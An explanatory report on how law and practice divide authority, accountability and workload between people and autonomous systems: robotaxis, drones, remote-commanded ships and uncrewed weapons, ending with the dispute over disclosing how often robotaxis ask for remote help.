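The German law closely fits our truck's request to use the hard shoulder. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must put itself in a safe state, propose manoeuvres and send the technical supervisor the data needed to choose. This person can approve a manoeuvre that breaks the rule, but the vehicle must refuse any that would endanger people. The vehicle's keeper remains liable for damage regardless of fault and must also insure the technical supervisor.

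The American argument is about driving licences, but Germany's 2022 ordinance accompanying the Act requires technical supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree, as well as a licence. An engineer may better understand why the software's output is uncertain, but it is less clear that a degree helps anyone interpret a road worker's gestures. The requirement also makes the job more expensive to fill.

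Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 concentrates on accountability. It divides it among three parties:

- An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives itself.
- A "user-in-charge" sits in a vehicle that may need a person to take over. They cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives while it is driving itself, but they remain responsible for matters such as insurance.
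- A licensed operator oversees journeys that have no user-in-charge, such as robotaxi trips, and has to deal with problems that arise.

The user-in-charge loses this immunity if the car issues a takeover request and the time allowed runs out. The Act therefore makes accountability depend on timing, and its fairness depends on whether the user has long enough to take over. In June 2025 the government set a target of bringing the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, with small passenger services allowed to start earlier.

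Under UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, a car that asks its driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself. Drivers in the take-over experiments responded in under three seconds on average, so ten seconds would be enough for most people to put their hands on the wheel, but someone who had been asleep would need the car to stop.

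The UN's vehicle regulators planned to vote in June 2026 on a broader regulation covering automated driving systems in general. Their draft relies on the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case and monitoring of vehicles in service. It is therefore closer to California's approach than to a list of tasks for people and machines. This approach suits software that changes every few months, but regulators need enough expertise to recognise a bad safety case.

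### Drones and the disappearing pilot

Under the main US rules for small drones, known as Part 107, a certified remote pilot must keep the aircraft in view and fly only one at a time, unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. The remote pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. Giving one person the task, the authority and the accountability makes it clear who is responsible, but it also makes large delivery fleets impractical.

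In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a separate set of rules for drone flights beyond visual line of sight. It would replace the pilot with an operations supervisor, who would oversee the company's whole operation, and flight coordinators, who would oversee individual flights and intervene when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate, because the drones would fly themselves and the coordinators would use a limited set of commands instead of manual controls. The company would carry most of the responsibility for safe operation. The final rule could differ from the proposal.

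The proposal changes the role mainly because manual flying skill would no longer be useful. Tempo also supports the change. A helicopter flying at 100 knots covers a kilometre in about 20 seconds, and a coordinator with several drones might spend most of that time finding the right one on the screen, so the software has to detect the helicopter and move the drone out of its way.

Professional pilots could reasonably object that certification also teaches judgement about weather and airspace, and that certificate holders have a personal stake in refusing unsafe flights. An employee without a certificate may find it harder to resist a manager who wants the parcels delivered. But a company that chooses the aircraft, routes and staffing has more influence over safety than a person who can only press "land", and the proposal at least makes the company answer for those choices. Its success would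 depend on whether coordinators could stop a flight without being punished for the delay.

### Ships and the master ashore

Maritime law has traditionally given a ship's master, the officer in command, authority that the owner cannot easily override. SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea, forbids owners and charterers to stop the master from making decisions the master considers necessary for safety.

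The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has kept this principle in its work on a code for autonomous ships. In 2023 its joint working group agreed that every such ship should have a human master, whatever its level of automation. The master need not be on board but must be able to intervene when necessary. The IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code in May 2026 and bring a mandatory one into force in January 2032.

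A master can keep this authority at sea because there is often plenty of time. Two ships approaching head-on at 12 knots each, six nautical miles apart, have

6 / (12 + 12) = 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes.

That is long enough for software to call a master on shore, who can look at the radar and speak to the other ship by radio. In a harbour, two ships a quarter of a mile apart and approaching head-on at six knots each have 75 seconds before they meet. A large ship may be unable to stop or turn far enough in that time, so the important decisions have to come earlier.

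The working group accepted that only one remote operations centre should be responsible for a ship at any given time, which prevents two centres from each assuming that the other is watching. It also accepted that a master might be responsible for several ships at once under certain conditions. A master could then be formally in command of two ships with urgent problems at the same time, and it would be unfair to judge the master as if they had been on both bridges. The owner decides how many ships each master has, and should have to answer for that decision.

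An autonomous ship without a crew also loses the other work that crew members do. Some of this work, such as noticing a strange smell in the engine room, may not appear in any task analysis. The master ashore has the authority to send someone to investigate but has no one aboard to send.

### Weapons and uncrewed combat aircraft

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgement earlier, by choosing where, when and against what to use the weapon.

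Critics of this approach want a legal requirement for "meaningful human control", because "appropriate" leaves the armed forces to judge how much human involvement is enough. Defenders answer that the right amount varies with the weapon. A person can approve an attack on a stationary building an hour ahead, but may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. The directive reflects this difference by exempting some operator-supervised weapons from its special senior review, including those that defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle individually.

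Patriot's automatic mode suits attacks of this kind. Their tempo can justify giving the weapon authority to fire while they last, but the 2003 shootdowns show that the same arrangement is dangerous when many friendly aircraft are in the air.

The directive places accountability on people, requiring those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. It also requires training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or get further human input. This limits how long and where a weapon can act on an earlier decision when circumstances change.

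Uncrewed combat aircraft raise a different problem, because the person directing them may also be flying a fighter. The US Air Force's early plans for its "collaborative combat aircraft" assumed two for each of 500 fighters. In a training exercise that the Air Force Research Laboratory announced in July 2025, the crews of an F-16 and an F-15E each directed two uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyries. That October, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an uncrewed MQ-20 in flight.

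In an Australian test in December 2025, an uncrewed MQ-28 fired a missile at a target drone while working with a fighter and an E-7A radar aircraft. According to Boeing, which makes the MQ-28, the E-7A's crew authorised the shot. They had a broader view of the airspace and did not have to fly a fighter at the same time.

Suppose that a fighter pilot spends 60% of their time on their own aircraft, and that each uncrewed aircraft needs 10 seconds of attention after every 50 seconds of running alone. Each uncrewed aircraft then takes up a sixth of the pilot's time. Two would bring the total to 93%, well above the 70% at which performance tends to suffer. Several crew members on a radar aircraft could share the work of supervising the uncrewed aircraft. But in combat they might lose contact with those aircraft when a pilot flying nearby could still reach them.

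The announcements show that these arrangements are technically possible, but they do not report crews' workload or how often crews missed something, so outsiders cannot tell whether two aircraft per pilot is a sensible number. The Air Force's interest in the number is partly financial, since an uncrewed aircraft costs much less than a fighter and needs no additional pilot on board.

### Cost and staffing as a fourth influence

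Companies with similar vehicles divide responsibility differently, so complexity, tempo and training are not the only factors. When a robotaxi is stuck behind a barricade, the problem is much the same for any company, but Tesla lets a person drive the car out remotely, while Motional sends a crew if advice fails. Part of the difference may be technical, because a company with less capable software needs a remote driver more. But Tesla's stated reason is the wait for someone to arrive, which a company can shorten by employing more people near its cars.

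Staffing can also make a company more cautious. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will reduce the number of available robotaxis, add staff or move requests to another centre. Taking cars off the road loses fares but keeps waits for remote help short. The policy is sensible for ordinary peaks, but it cannot help cars already stuck when a whole city loses power.

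The commercial case for driverless vehicles depends on removing the supervisor. A company that keeps one person watching each car from a desk saves little on wages, while a company whose staff only answer requests can share those staff across dozens of cars. Companies therefore have a strong interest in how assistance is distinguished from driving, and they helped define the difference. Interiano says Aurora "led the charge" in defining remote assistance within the industry consortium that published the 2023 best practice. Waymo's outside auditors later checked whether its staff's work met that definition.

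This does not make the distinction wrong, since remote driving is more sensitive to delay and engineers from the industry know the systems better than anyone else. But it is a reason for regulators to write their own definitions, as California has, and to test them against what staff actually do. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion article, says regulators should know which actions a remote helper can authorise, how the company logs them and how quickly it can withdraw that authority. According to the article, NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Those standards could include these limits on remote helpers.

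Money influences the other sectors in much the same way. A shipowner saves more if one master can command several ships, and a delivery company saves more if one coordinator can oversee many drones. The saving is legitimate, but the number of vehicles assigned to each person also determines how long a ship or drone waits for help. When the organisation that benefits also sets that number, someone else needs to see the evidence that it is safe.

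### The dispute over how often people step in

Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven road-vehicle companies how many remote sessions they had per mile or per trip, and what proportion of those sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan. His office reports that all seven refused to disclose the frequency. It argues that the companies' claims about autonomy are misleading if people often help the vehicles, and that the public needs the figures to judge the risks.

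The companies gave several reasons in their letters to Markey. Waymo and Tesla called such information a trade secret, and Waymo argued that competitors could use it to learn about its engineering progress and growth plans. Nuro was concerned that disclosing operational details could create security vulnerabilities. May Mobility pointed out that companies have no standard way to count sessions, so comparisons could mislead, and that its own rate changes quickly as the software improves.

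Waymo also considers the number of requests a poor measure of performance, because its cars resolve most of them before a person answers. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that company A's cars make 100 requests per 1,000 miles. The cars resolve 90 of them before a person answers, nine answers confirm what the car already planned, and one changes the plan. Company B's cars make ten requests over the same distance, and all ten answers change the plan. Company A's cars make ten times as many requests, but they depend on people for a new plan only a tenth as often.

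However, Markey also asked what proportion of sessions changed the driving plan, which would distinguish A from B. The companies' objection to the raw count is a good reason to publish the two figures together, but it does not explain why they withheld both.

The trade-secret argument is stronger against publishing the figures than against giving them to a regulator. Waymo objected to putting them in a letter that might become public without legal protection, and Tesla offered to discuss other ways to address Senator Markey's concerns. The records should exist, since the companies that described their procedures told Markey that they log remote sessions or the actions taken in them. Germany already requires vehicle keepers to store the number and times of the manoeuvres that technical supervisors approve, and its motor transport authority can demand the data. California's new reporting rules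 usefully include system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, but the list in the California DMV's announcement does not mention requests for help.

Companies would rather have the public judge them by crashes. Streetsblog USA cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Crash rates are better evidence of safety than counts of requests for help, since a car can request help often and still rarely hit anyone. But the article also notes that crash figures leave out incidents in which cars block ambulances or pass school buses. The figures also measure the software and its human helpers together, so they cannot show how the service would perform if the helpers were overloaded.

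Publishing request counts could make vehicles less safe. If investors and journalists ranked companies by how rarely their cars requested help, engineers would have an incentive to reduce requests, even when a request was warranted. Regulators could weaken that incentive by collecting the figures confidentially and reviewing them alongside wrong answers, waiting times and traffic violations. A company that halved its requests would then have to show that its cars were not making more mistakes.
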